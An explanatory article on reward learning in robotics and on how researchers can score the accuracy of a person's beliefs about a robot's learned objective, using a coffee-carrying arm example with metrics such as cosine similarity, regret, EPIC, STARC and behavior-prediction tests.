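# Measuring the accuracy of people's mental models of a robot's learned objective

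## A robot's learned objective and a person's belief about it

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot infers its objective from people instead of following one that an engineer has fully specified. The robot learns a scoring rule, called its learned objective or learned reward, and acts to score as highly as it can. The people who teach it form beliefs about what it has learned. These beliefs are part of a mental model, psychologists' term for a person's picture of how something works, and they can be wrong. A teacher may think the robot has learned something when it has not, or keep repeating a lesson it learned long ago. Measuring the accuracy of a teacher's mental model means comparing what the person believes about the robot's objective with the objective the robot actually has.

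### How a robot gets an objective from people

Take a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, open with this scenario; they tried out their own teaching method in simulation and with people who taught a physical Franka arm. The arm needs some way to tell a good carry from a bad one, and for this it uses features, measurable aspects of behavior that count towards the reward. Three will do here: how upright the cup stays, how far it keeps from the laptop, and how short the path is. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number is always better. Each feature also has a weight, a number saying how much it counts. The reward for a whole carry is the weights times the features, summed:

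reward = (upright weight × upright) + (distance weight × distance) + (short-path weight × short path)

Roboticists call this weighted sum of features a linear reward. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one carry, and a policy is the rule that determines what the arm does in each situation. The weights determine the policy because the arm picks the movements that give the most reward. A linear reward can still suit real tasks because a single feature can be arbitrarily complicated, as Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. They use the same form for a self-driving car that trades safety against efficiency.

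Suppose the arm has two routes. A detour around the laptop scores 0.9 for upright, 0.9 for distance and 0.3 for short path, while a straight line past the keyboard scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. With respective weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the detour totals 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.84 and the straight line 0.62, so the arm takes the detour. With weights of (0.6, 0, 0.4), the arm takes the straight line, which totals 0.90 against 0.66 for the detour.

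The arm can learn its weights from several kinds of human input. In a demonstration, the teacher moves the arm through the task herself, and the learning algorithm looks for weights under which her trajectory would score well. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn behavior. In a comparison, the teacher sees two trajectories and picks the better one. Suppose she picks the detour over the straight line. The cup stays equally upright on both routes, so if she chose carefully, 0.7 times the distance weight must be greater than 0.6 times the short-path weight. A correction is any input meant to change what the robot has already learned, such as a push on the arm, a spoken instruction or a new demonstration.

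The robot may still learn the wrong weights. Merker and colleagues describe a teacher who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, while her distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. She cares about the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. Current methods tend to treat such inconsistency as indifference and give the feature a low weight. In the formal model that Merker and colleagues use, demonstrations with higher rewards are more likely, but each feature's weight is multiplied by a second number that represents how consistently the teacher attended to that feature. When attention is close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the true weight. The demonstrations then fit a teacher who cares about the laptop but was too busy to attend to it just as well as one who doesn't care about it, and further analysis of the same data cannot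 distinguish the two.

### What the teacher wants, what the robot has learned, what the teacher believes

Ana has taught the arm in this way. She wants weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but the arm has learned (0.6, 0, 0.4). It gives no weight to the laptop and has shifted most of that weight to short paths, because her demonstrations happened to be quick. Ana thinks the lesson went well, so she believes the arm has learned the weights she wants, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Her colleague Ben wants the same behavior but has watched the arm pass close to the laptop, and he believes it has learned (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The numbers are illustrative.

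| | Upright | Distance from laptop | Short path | Route with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Detour (0.84 to 0.62) |
| Learned | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Straight line (0.90 to 0.66) |
| Ana's belief | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Detour (0.84 to 0.62) |
| Ben's belief | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Straight line (0.83 to 0.66) |

These rows are easy to confuse. Comparing the wanted weights with the learned ones shows whether the robot will do the right thing, and much of the work on value alignment (getting a machine's objectives to agree with people's) concerns this match. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), for example, develops efficient tests that let a person check another agent's values against her own reward. The accuracy of a mental model depends on a different comparison, between the learned weights and the believed ones. Ben is dealing with the same badly taught arm as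 Ana, but his belief about it is nearly right. The field's terminology doesn't help to distinguish the two comparisons. In a review, McKinlay (2025) finds that definitions of value alignment are diverse and often shallow, when papers define it at all.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses separate symbols for the user's true values, the robot's estimate of those values, and the user's estimate of the robot's current values. In its experiment, 135 people played a browser game in which each commanded three simulated robot scouts. The game told each player how much weight to give four goals, such as saving time or collecting resources. The scouts had to infer these weights from the proposals the player accepted or rejected, and players occasionally set sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current weights were. In one group of 45 players,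 who saw the scouts' proposals without any explanation, the scouts' estimates of the players' values improved over the game, but the players' estimates of the scouts' values did not.

Ben need not have numerical weights in mind. According to Huang and colleagues, a person can understand an objective through an implicit, qualitative sense of the trade-offs, without being able to write down the equation or even assign the correct reward to a given behavior. The believed weights in the table represent such a sense. How close they must be to the learned weights to count as correct is a separate question.

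### How people infer an objective from behavior

Ana and Ben cannot see the weights, so they have to infer them from what the arm does. People often infer one another's preferences in the same way. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a café when the office has a free coffee machine, which suggests that she values good coffee.

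Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this everyday reasoning into a computational model. An observer, on their account, assumes that the agent plans more or less efficiently towards its goal, and then runs the planning in reverse with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal given what the agent did. The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well that goal would explain the actions, assuming the agent usually but not always takes the best step available. The second term, the prior, is how plausible the observer found the goal before she saw the agent act.

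Baker and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 members of the MIT subject pool. Participants watched animated agents, rather than robots, move through simple mazes, and were told the agents were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. When the alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, they gave a lower rating to the goal it could have reached sooner through the gap, as the model would. The best version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 in the three experiments.

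Those figures are very high, but they are for ratings averaged over everyone in the experiment, so they describe a crowd better than any single observer. They also show that the model's output matches people's judgments, but not that those judgments are correct. The prior assumption that agents can change their goals worked best in the first two experiments, and the assumption that agents make an intermediate stop worked best in the third, which suggests that people bring different expectations to different tasks.

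Later work has widened the approach. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists inverse-planning models that closely match how observers infer preferences, costs and even habits. Habits were a problem for the original account. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) argue that people often act out of habit, and that an observer who reads every act as a rational plan will sometimes be mistaken. Observers could make a similar mistake with a robot. If the arm's planning software produces a clumsy path, an observer who assumes efficiency will look for a reason behind it.

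*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) applies the same Bayesian account to people who infer a robot's goals or reward weights by watching it. When a robot arm exaggerated its movement to the right, participants worked out sooner that it was heading for the goal on the right. Huang and colleagues add that people can only make such inferences approximately, since they may be unable to tell the best trajectory from one that is very slightly worse.

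### Projecting one's own goals onto the robot

Bayes' rule also explains how Ana could watch the same arm as Ben and learn much less from it. Suppose there are only two possible objectives, the wanted weights and the learned ones, and the arm takes the straight line. Under a noisy-choice rule like the one Baker and colleagues use (a softmax, here with its determinism parameter set to 5), the straight line has a probability of about 0.25 if the arm has the wanted weights and 0.77 if it has the learned ones. After one carry, an observer who started with even odds is 75% sure that the arm has the learned weights. Ana starts out 95% sure that it has the wanted weights. She is still 86% sure after one carry, and her confidence doesn't drop below half until the third, when it falls to 39%.

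A teacher's own wishes can enter her belief through the prior. She knows what she meant to teach, and may naturally assume that the robot learned it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) predicts that people will project beliefs and intentions onto robots, and describes this as helpful for value alignment. But people can attribute a goal to a robot without assuming that it shares their own, and there is little direct evidence that they make this further assumption. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people about an animated learning agent. They suspect projection in a remark that the agent was seeking the exit "as safely as possible", since its reward had no term for safety, but they did not test this interpretation. Observers may also differ for reasons unrelated to their wishes. According to *Understanding individual differences in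 theory of mind via representation of minds*, two people can draw different conclusions from the same action because they have different ideas of the kind of mind behind it.

Projection is also hard to detect. If the arm had learned (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), Ana's belief would be perfectly accurate, but only because the teaching had worked. A test can distinguish a teacher who understands the robot from one who is describing her own wishes only when the learned weights differ from the weights the teacher wants.

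Watching the robot more won't necessarily correct Ana's belief either. When no laptop is near the path, the straight line is best under both sets of weights, so she could watch a hundred carries without seeing any evidence against her view. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car alone on a highway, which drives at the speed limit and stays in its lane whether its objective is aggressive or defensive. They still expect people's mental models to improve naturally with more examples. The players who got no explanations in Yuan and colleagues' game are a counterexample, though perhaps a hard case, because the scouts were still learning and their weights changed while the players were trying to infer them.

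### Why a teacher needs an accurate belief

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe value alignment as two-way communication. A person and a robot work together to maximize the same reward, which only the person knows. In the first direction, the robot infers the reward from the person's actions. Ideally, she acts pedagogically, choosing the actions that teach the robot the most even if others would finish the immediate task faster. Which actions teach the most depends on what the robot has already learned, so she has to track its estimate of the reward, which changes as she teaches.

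Sanneman and Shah suspect that tracking what the robot has learned is difficult, and in some settings intractable, for people with ordinary cognitive limits. They therefore want the robot to give the person feedback about its current estimate of the reward, so that she can see the gaps and teach to them. The paper considers only linear rewards and proposes an experiment without reporting one, so its argument for this feedback rests on plausibility. Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), develops this two-way exchange into a general framework and reports a series of experiments with human participants on ways of explaining rewards.

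Ana therefore has no reason to spend her next lesson on the laptop, whereas Ben would start there. Underestimating what the robot has learned also wastes time. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a hypothetical assistive robot that has learned where each dish belongs but is uncertain how high to carry it. The robot asks its user to compare trajectories that pass near the table or far from it. Only the height matters for this question, so some of the trajectories stack the dishes in the wrong place. The user sees a misplaced plate and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes, although it did so several questions earlier.

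## What counts as a correct belief: choosing the standard for scoring

Ben's belief about the arm is clearly closer to the truth than Ana's. To say how much closer, or whether Ben is close enough to count as correct, a researcher needs a scoring standard, which is a ground truth to mark answers against. Even if the robot's true objective is the ground truth, several different sets of numbers can describe that objective equally well, and two reasonable ways of marking the same answer can give very different scores.

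### Different rewards, same behavior

Suppose another teacher says the arm's weights are (6, 0, 4). The arm has learned (0.6, 0, 0.4), so each of her weights is ten times the arm's. Under her weights the straight line scores 9.0 and the detour 6.6, so she still correctly predicts that the arm will take the straight line. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which trajectory scores highest, so she will correctly predict every trajectory the arm chooses.

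Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. A robot that earns points only at the end of a task learns slowly, so engineers often add a bonus for progress to the reward. For example, the arm might gain a point for each unit of distance it moves towards the far side of the table and lose a point for each unit it moves back. On a wandering route, the points lost moving back cancel the extra points gained moving forward. Every route between the same two places therefore earns the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how the routes rank.

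Shaping assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. A step from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trajectory, the middle terms cancel, leaving one term for the first state and one for the last. If the task runs indefinitely and γ is below 1, the last state's term shrinks to zero, and the robot cannot change the first state's term because it cannot change where it started.

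Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if rescaling and shaping turn one into the other:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ greater than 0

Here a is the action taken in state s. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies wherever the robot starts and however its environment responds to its actions. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is the only addition with this guarantee, because any other addition will change the best behavior for some reward in some environment.

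A fair standard should give full marks to any belief that is equivalent to the learned reward. Rescaling is easy to handle, for instance by telling people that the weights must add up to 1. Shaping is harder, because a shaping bonus can look like another feature in the robot's objective.

### Scoring Ana and Ben

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures roboticists use to check how well a robot has learned a user's weights. Most compare either the weights themselves or the rewards they lead to. The same formulas can score a person's beliefs, with the robot's learned weights as the truth and the person's believed weights as the estimate.

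Cosine similarity, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora call alignment, measures how closely two weight vectors point in the same direction. For believed weights b and learned weights w it is

cosine similarity = (b · w) / (‖b‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching weights and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For Ana, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34 and the denominator about 0.467, so she scores 0.73. Ben scores 0.98.

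Squared weight error adds up the squared differences between matching weights, which gives 0.26 for Ana and 0.02 for Ben. Dividing by the number of weights gives the mean squared error. Rescaling an answer doesn't change its cosine similarity, but it can greatly increase its squared error. The teacher who answered (6, 0, 4) has a cosine similarity of 1 and a squared error of 42.

Relative reward scores a belief by the behavior it implies. It takes the trajectory that would be best if the belief were true and divides that trajectory's reward under the learned weights by the highest reward available. Ana's weights favor the detour, which earns 0.66 under the learned weights, while the best trajectory, the straight line, earns 0.90. Her relative reward is 0.66 / 0.90 = 0.73, which matches her cosine similarity only by coincidence. Regret subtracts the two rewards instead, so Ana's is 0.90 −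 0.66 = 0.24. Ben's weights favor the straight line, so his relative reward is 1 and his regret is 0.

| Belief | Cosine similarity | Squared weight error | Relative reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Ben (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

The last row shows a person who does not know what the arm has learned and spreads the weight evenly. This guess has a higher cosine similarity than Ana's belief. When no weight can be negative, cosine similarity cannot fall below 0, and even an uninformed answer can score well. A score such as 0.73 therefore means little without the score for guessing as a comparison.

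Shaping also makes cosine similarity misleading. If the arm's reward included the progress bonus from above as a fourth feature with a weight of 1, a person who got the other three weights right but left out the bonus would score 0.58. Yet she would predict the arm's choice correctly on every carry between the same two places.

Relative reward and regret avoid that problem, but they depend on the scene. At a more crowded table, a wide route might score 0.9 for upright, 0.9 for distance and 0.7 for short path, while a narrow route scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The arm takes the narrow route because its own weights give that route a total of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the wide one. Ana's and Ben's weights both favor the wide route, so both have a regret of 0.04 and a relative reward of 0.95. On this table alone, Ben appears to understand the arm no better than Ana does.

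### How far similar weights guarantee similar behavior

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show the same instability in a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed along smooth curves. The reward penalizes two features, path length and jerkiness, so its values are negative. The user weights the features equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A puts the weights at (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B at (0.6, 0.4). Both estimates have the same squared error and a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the user's weights.

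| | Reward in scene 1 | Regret in scene 1 | Reward in scene 2 | Regret in scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's weights | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

The second scene differs from the first only in where the goal is, yet A and B swap places. In relative reward, A goes from 0.98 to 0.95 and B from 0.92 to 1. (The published table prints ".1" for that last value, but B earns exactly the best possible reward and has zero regret, so by the paper's own formula it must be 1.)

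Two theorems give the worst case. The first shows that the reward lost to a wrong estimate has no upper limit, however close the cosine similarity is to 1, unless it is exactly 1. The second shows that an estimate can earn nearly all the available reward in one scene while in other scenes the best guarantee is a relative reward of 0. Both results arise because the best trajectory doesn't change smoothly with the weights. For example, when a robot plans around an obstacle, a wide range of weights may produce the same tight detour, until a slightly higher weight on short paths sends the robot around the other side.

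Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how the scores relate in three planning problems: the vehicle, now with a third feature for closeness to people; a driving simulation with four features; and a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features and trajectories from an earlier study on a real system. They drew 100 random sets of weights, used some as the users' true weights, and treated every set as a possible estimate. The study involved no human participants and no robot learning. Over 40 repetitions, the mean correlation between cosine similarity and relative reward was 0.41 for the vehicle, 0.45 for driving and 0.45 for the drinks. For individual users and scenes, the correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some vehicle scenes, an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 yielded less than a quarter of the available reward on a normalized scale.

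Relative reward didn't carry over reliably from one scene to another either. Its mean correlation between scenes was 0.44 for the vehicle and 0.48 for driving, but 0.80 for the drinks.

These results concern a robot's estimate of a user's weights, whereas Ana and Ben are estimating a robot's weights, so applying the results to people's beliefs is an inference. The theorems should still hold, since the mathematics is the same whoever makes the estimate. The correlations are less certain to hold, because they come from random errors and people's errors may follow a pattern. Ana's do, because she believes that the arm learned what she wanted. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also note that their planning problems are relatively simple. Still, a correlation of about 0.45 is too weak for one score to replace the other, and testing a person on several scenes is safer than relying on one.

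### Comparing whole rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that disregards rescaling and shaping from the start. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It works on single steps instead of whole trajectories. The method first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

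E[…] is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the reward of every step that leaves state s, the average for those steps rises by the same amount, so subtracting it removes the effect. The other terms remove the effect of shaping tied to the state the step arrives in and of any constant added to every reward. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a broad sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1.

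Two pairs of rewards for a robot on a three-by-three grid illustrate the EPIC distance. The rewards in the first pair look quite different, but one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other, so their distance is 0. The rewards in the second pair lead to the same best route if the robot always moves where it intends to, but on a slippery floor, one of them makes a longer route worthwhile to avoid the risk of a heavily penalized fall. Their distance is 0.27. A person who mistook one of these rewards for the other would predict every move correctly on a dry floor, but not on a slippery one.

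Gleave and colleagues give an even simpler case of being right by luck. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach, it goes to C, the user's least favorite. An observer who wrongly believes that the agent shares the user's preferences would pass any behavioral test in which A was available.

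EPIC can miss a difference between two rewards if the sampled steps rarely reach the places where they differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot that gives more reward than the real goal. In a simulated maze, an expert's steps almost never came near that spot, so the measured distance between the two rewards was close to zero. Adding random movements to the sample revealed a large difference. Questions put to a person can likewise reveal false beliefs only about the situations they cover.

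A small EPIC distance puts an upper bound on regret if the sample is broad enough. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that this bound fails when regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies, which they consider more meaningful. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also accounts for how the environment responds to the robot's actions. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. In their tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments, the basic STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

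STARC is harder to use on realistic tasks. In a simulation with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, probably because sampling noise can only raise the estimate. The estimate was about 1.4 for a random reward and 1.7 for an opposite one, so the three rewards were ranked correctly. Such an estimate could show that Ben is closer to the truth than Ana, but not whether either is close.

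Both methods also need the person's belief expressed as a reward that a computer can evaluate at every step. Ben can supply one by setting a slider for each weight, but someone with only an intuitive sense of the trade-offs can't.

### Comparing rankings

Ranking trajectories asks less of people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well a reward matches an expert's preferences. The expert compares pairs of trajectories, the reward ranks the same pairs, and the coefficient (a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings) measures how far they agree:

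coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of trajectory pairs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the expert. The result ranges from −1, complete disagreement, to 1. Rescaling the reward never changes the result, and neither does shaping, as long as the trajectories all start from the same state or the same mix of states.

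Muslimani and colleagues ask people what they themselves prefer. To measure a mental model, a researcher would instead ask which trajectory the robot would score higher. Suppose Ana and Ben rank the detour, the straight line, and a hurried route that tilts the cup (0.3 for upright, 0.5 for distance, 0.9 for short path). The learned weights give the straight line 0.90, the detour 0.66, and the hurried route 0.54. Ben's weights give the same order, so he scores 1. Ana's weights put the detour ahead of the straight line but match the learned order on the other two pairs. With two matching pairs and one mismatch out of three, she scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

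Ben's perfect score is partly due to an easy test. Adding the two routes at the crowded table as another pair would have caught his mistake about the laptop. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves a related result about machines. A sufficiently low error on test data guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic sets of test data allow high regret. By analogy, a researcher should choose pairs on which the likely mistakes lead to different answers.

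Work since then has used the coefficient in two ways. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with known ones. In a simulated task where a humanoid had to stand, five learning methods scored between −0.01 and 0.63. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave it to people as feedback. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of a simulated moon lander to match an expert's preferences. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and the other five saw only the total reward of each trajectory. Landers trained on the final weights touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for the first group and 20% for the second. The groups were tiny and results varied a lot within each, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The practitioners were also designing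 a reward, and the study did not test whether they understood one that a robot had already learned.

The choice between these measures depends on what the score is for. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) makes this choice explicit for robots that learn by asking questions. The designer picks the measure of alignment, and each measure treats a different set of rewards as interchangeable. The same reasoning applies to scoring people's beliefs. Someone who only has to keep out of the arm's way needs to predict its path, so regret or rankings are enough. Ana has to decide what to teach next, so she needs to know which feature has the wrong weight.

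### When there is no readable reward

All of these scores assume that someone can look up what the robot has learned. For the coffee arm, that means reading three numbers, but many robots don't store what they have learned in such a readable form.

A neural reward is a network that takes in a situation, perhaps as a camera image, and outputs a score. None of its internal numbers stands for "distance from the laptop", so there is no weight for Ana to be right or wrong about. A researcher can still ask her to predict or rank the scores it gives to trajectories. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) presents a method that shows part of a trajectory next to an altered version, with the reward for each. For example, a car might earn 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving. A statistical model that stood in for a human learner picked up a substantial part of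 the reward from these pairs, but not all of it. Wehner did not test the explanations on people. He also cites earlier work that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural reward. It is easier to question people about a tree, but their answers are then scored against the imitation rather than the neural reward itself.

Scoring on trajectories is also difficult because a network's output may make little sense away from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this problem with EPIC, which evaluates rewards on steps that the robot may never take. Gleave and colleagues found a serious case in their maze. One learning method trained a policy and a neural reward together, and the policy's average return was about −5, close to the −5.2 produced by the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward got only about −27. *On The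 Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports similar failures in rewards learned from people's comparisons. A person who watched the original policy could form a sensible idea of its goal and still be wrong about the network's scores on unfamiliar routes. It seems fairer to test her only on trajectories that the robot might plausibly take.

An end-to-end policy maps camera images directly to movements and may have no reward at all, for example if it learned by copying demonstrations. Researchers can then score people on whether they predict its behavior, though this also gives credit for correct predictions made for the wrong reasons. They can also infer a reward from the behavior and score people against that. But many rewards fit the same behavior, and the inference requires an assumption about how behavior follows from reward. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse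 Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a very mild error in that assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A person might then lose points for disagreeing with an incorrect inferred reward.

Researchers can avoid the guesswork by training agents on rewards they chose themselves, as some have done with agents that play Ms. Pacman. They then know the correct answer in advance, but only for those agents, and a result from a video game may not hold for a household robot. Training an agent on a reward also doesn't ensure that the agent pursues it. The essay *Reward Function Design* explains that many agents plan with a learned value function, an internal estimate of how good each situation is. Training pushes this estimate towards the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations.

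A robot that plans badly doesn't act on its reward, even though the reward is readable. Suppose Ana's next lesson succeeds and the arm learns the weights she wants, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but its planner fails to find the detour. The arm keeps taking the straight line, and more lessons about the laptop won't fix the planner. Ana's belief about the weights is now exactly right but her prediction is wrong, while Ben, whose weights are further off, predicts correctly. Researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a reward by the policy trained on it. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, points out that this method mixes up the quality of the reward with other things. A tester can keep them apart by scoring Ana separately on the weights and the behavior, or by using tasks so small that a computer can find the best trajectory exactly.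 Small tasks tell us less about real robots. Separate scores take longer to collect, but they would show whether Ana has misread the objective or merely trusts the planner too much.

The objective may also change during the test, because the robot is still learning. When the arm's weights moved from (0.6, 0, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), Ana's cosine similarity rose from 0.73 to 1 and Ben's fell from 0.98 to 0.79, although neither had changed their mind. Researchers can save the robot's weights when they ask each question and score the answer against that copy. The comparison should still work mid-lesson, because Gleave and colleagues found that the distance between a half-trained reward and the true one closely tracked regret throughout training. But every question interrupts the teaching, and a person who correctly describes the robot as it was five minutes ago gets the same low score as one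 who never understood it. Pausing the robot's learning during the questions keeps the correct answers fixed, but the test then measures how well people understand a robot that has stopped changing, which is easier than the task teachers face.

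## Predicting what the robot will do

In behavior prediction, a person predicts what the robot will do in a given situation. Ana watches the arm carry the cup a few times, sees a table laid out in a new way, and says which route the arm will take. The researcher then compares her answer with the route the arm takes. The researcher can learn a good deal about Ana's beliefs this way without asking her to state any weights, and the method works even on robots without a readable reward.

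In every such test, a person learns about the robot from demonstrations, explanations or both, then predicts what it will do in a new situation. Researchers then score the prediction. The situation has to be new because the person could answer from memory if it were familiar.

In the simplest tests, people predict the robot's next action. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched 20 steps by a human-controlled or scripted agent and then predicted its next five actions. In other tests, people see a few complete trajectories and pick the one the robot would choose. In the most demanding tests, they predict the whole path from start to finish. Narayan used this kind of test in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), with simulated robots on small grids. Some of her participants also saw incorrect paths and had to correct them to match what the robot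 would do.

The format determines how well a person can score by guessing. Blind guessing gets half the answers right when there are two options and a quarter when there are four. It gets very few right when people have to give the whole path. One of Narayan's worlds measured six squares by five, and an empty grid of that size has 126 shortest routes between opposite corners. A standard correction makes scores from different formats easier to compare:

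corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

Getting 70% of the answers right gives a corrected score of 0.4 with two options and 0.6 with four.

Few people guess blindly, though. Someone who has never seen the arm might still expect it to keep clear of a laptop. Narayan replaced mud with yellow squares and recharging stations with green hexagons so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. Their scores then depended more on what they had learned from the robot's behavior. But this substitution makes the test less realistic, since Ana will always know what a laptop is and have an opinion about coffee near it.

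### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the arm can take path A, with features (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) for upright, distance and short path, or path B, with features (0.9, 0.9, 0.4). Under its learned weights, (0.6, 0, 0.4), A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.70, so it takes A. Ana believes the weights are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), under which B scores 0.85 and A 0.62, so she predicts B. Ben believes they are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), under which A scores 0.83 and B 0.70, so he correctly predicts A. Asking which path the arm will take is therefore enough to distinguish Ana's belief from Ben's.

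Now suppose the paths are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.9). They differ only in how upright the cup stays, so anyone who thinks the arm's objective rewards keeping the cup upright at all will predict the first. Ana and Ben both predict correctly, and the researcher learns nothing about their disagreement over the laptop.

Subtracting one path's features from the other's shows what an item measures. A minus B is (0, −0.7, 0.5), so a person predicts A only if she thinks the distance weight is less than 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, of the short-path weight. Ben thinks it is a quarter of the short-path weight, so he passes even though the true distance weight is 0. The crowded table from the previous section is a stricter test. Its narrow route, (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), beats its wide route, (0.9, 0.9, 0.7), only if the distance weight is less than an eighth of the short-path weight, so Ben gets that one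 wrong.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) turns this idea into a measure of difficulty. The measure is the share of beliefs a person might hold about the weights that would lead them to the correct answer, and a smaller share means a harder item. The table applies this measure to the cup, treating every set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 as equally likely.

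| Choice | Arm takes | Ana predicts | Ben predicts | Share of possible beliefs that predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) or (0.4, 0.9, 0.9) | First path | First path | First path | 100% |
| Path A or path B | A | B | A | 42% |
| Narrow or wide route | Narrow | Wide | Wide | 11% |

A harder item isn't always more useful. The crowded table is the hardest of the three and cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, though it does reveal the small mistake of Ben's that path A leaves undetected. A person who believes the arm gives no weight to spills could also pass both of the harder items, because the cup stays equally upright on all four paths.

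Lee and colleagues tested their measure on 216 people recruited through Prolific, and removed four with unusually low scores. The participants watched simulated robots in three grid worlds. One robot delivered packages past mud and recharging stations, another crossed two kinds of tile, and a third could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Participants knew which features mattered in each world but had to infer their weights from five to seven demonstrations, which they could replay. They then predicted the robot's whole path in six new layouts per world, two each at low, medium and high difficulty. A path counted as correct only if it was optimal.

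To sort the layouts by difficulty, the researchers assumed that participants had learned whether each feature was good or bad for the robot, but not how good or bad. For example, the delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing a patch of mud and 1 point for each move, so it will make a detour of two extra moves to avoid the mud but not a detour of four. A person who has learned only that mud is bad may well expect the robot to make the detour in both cases.

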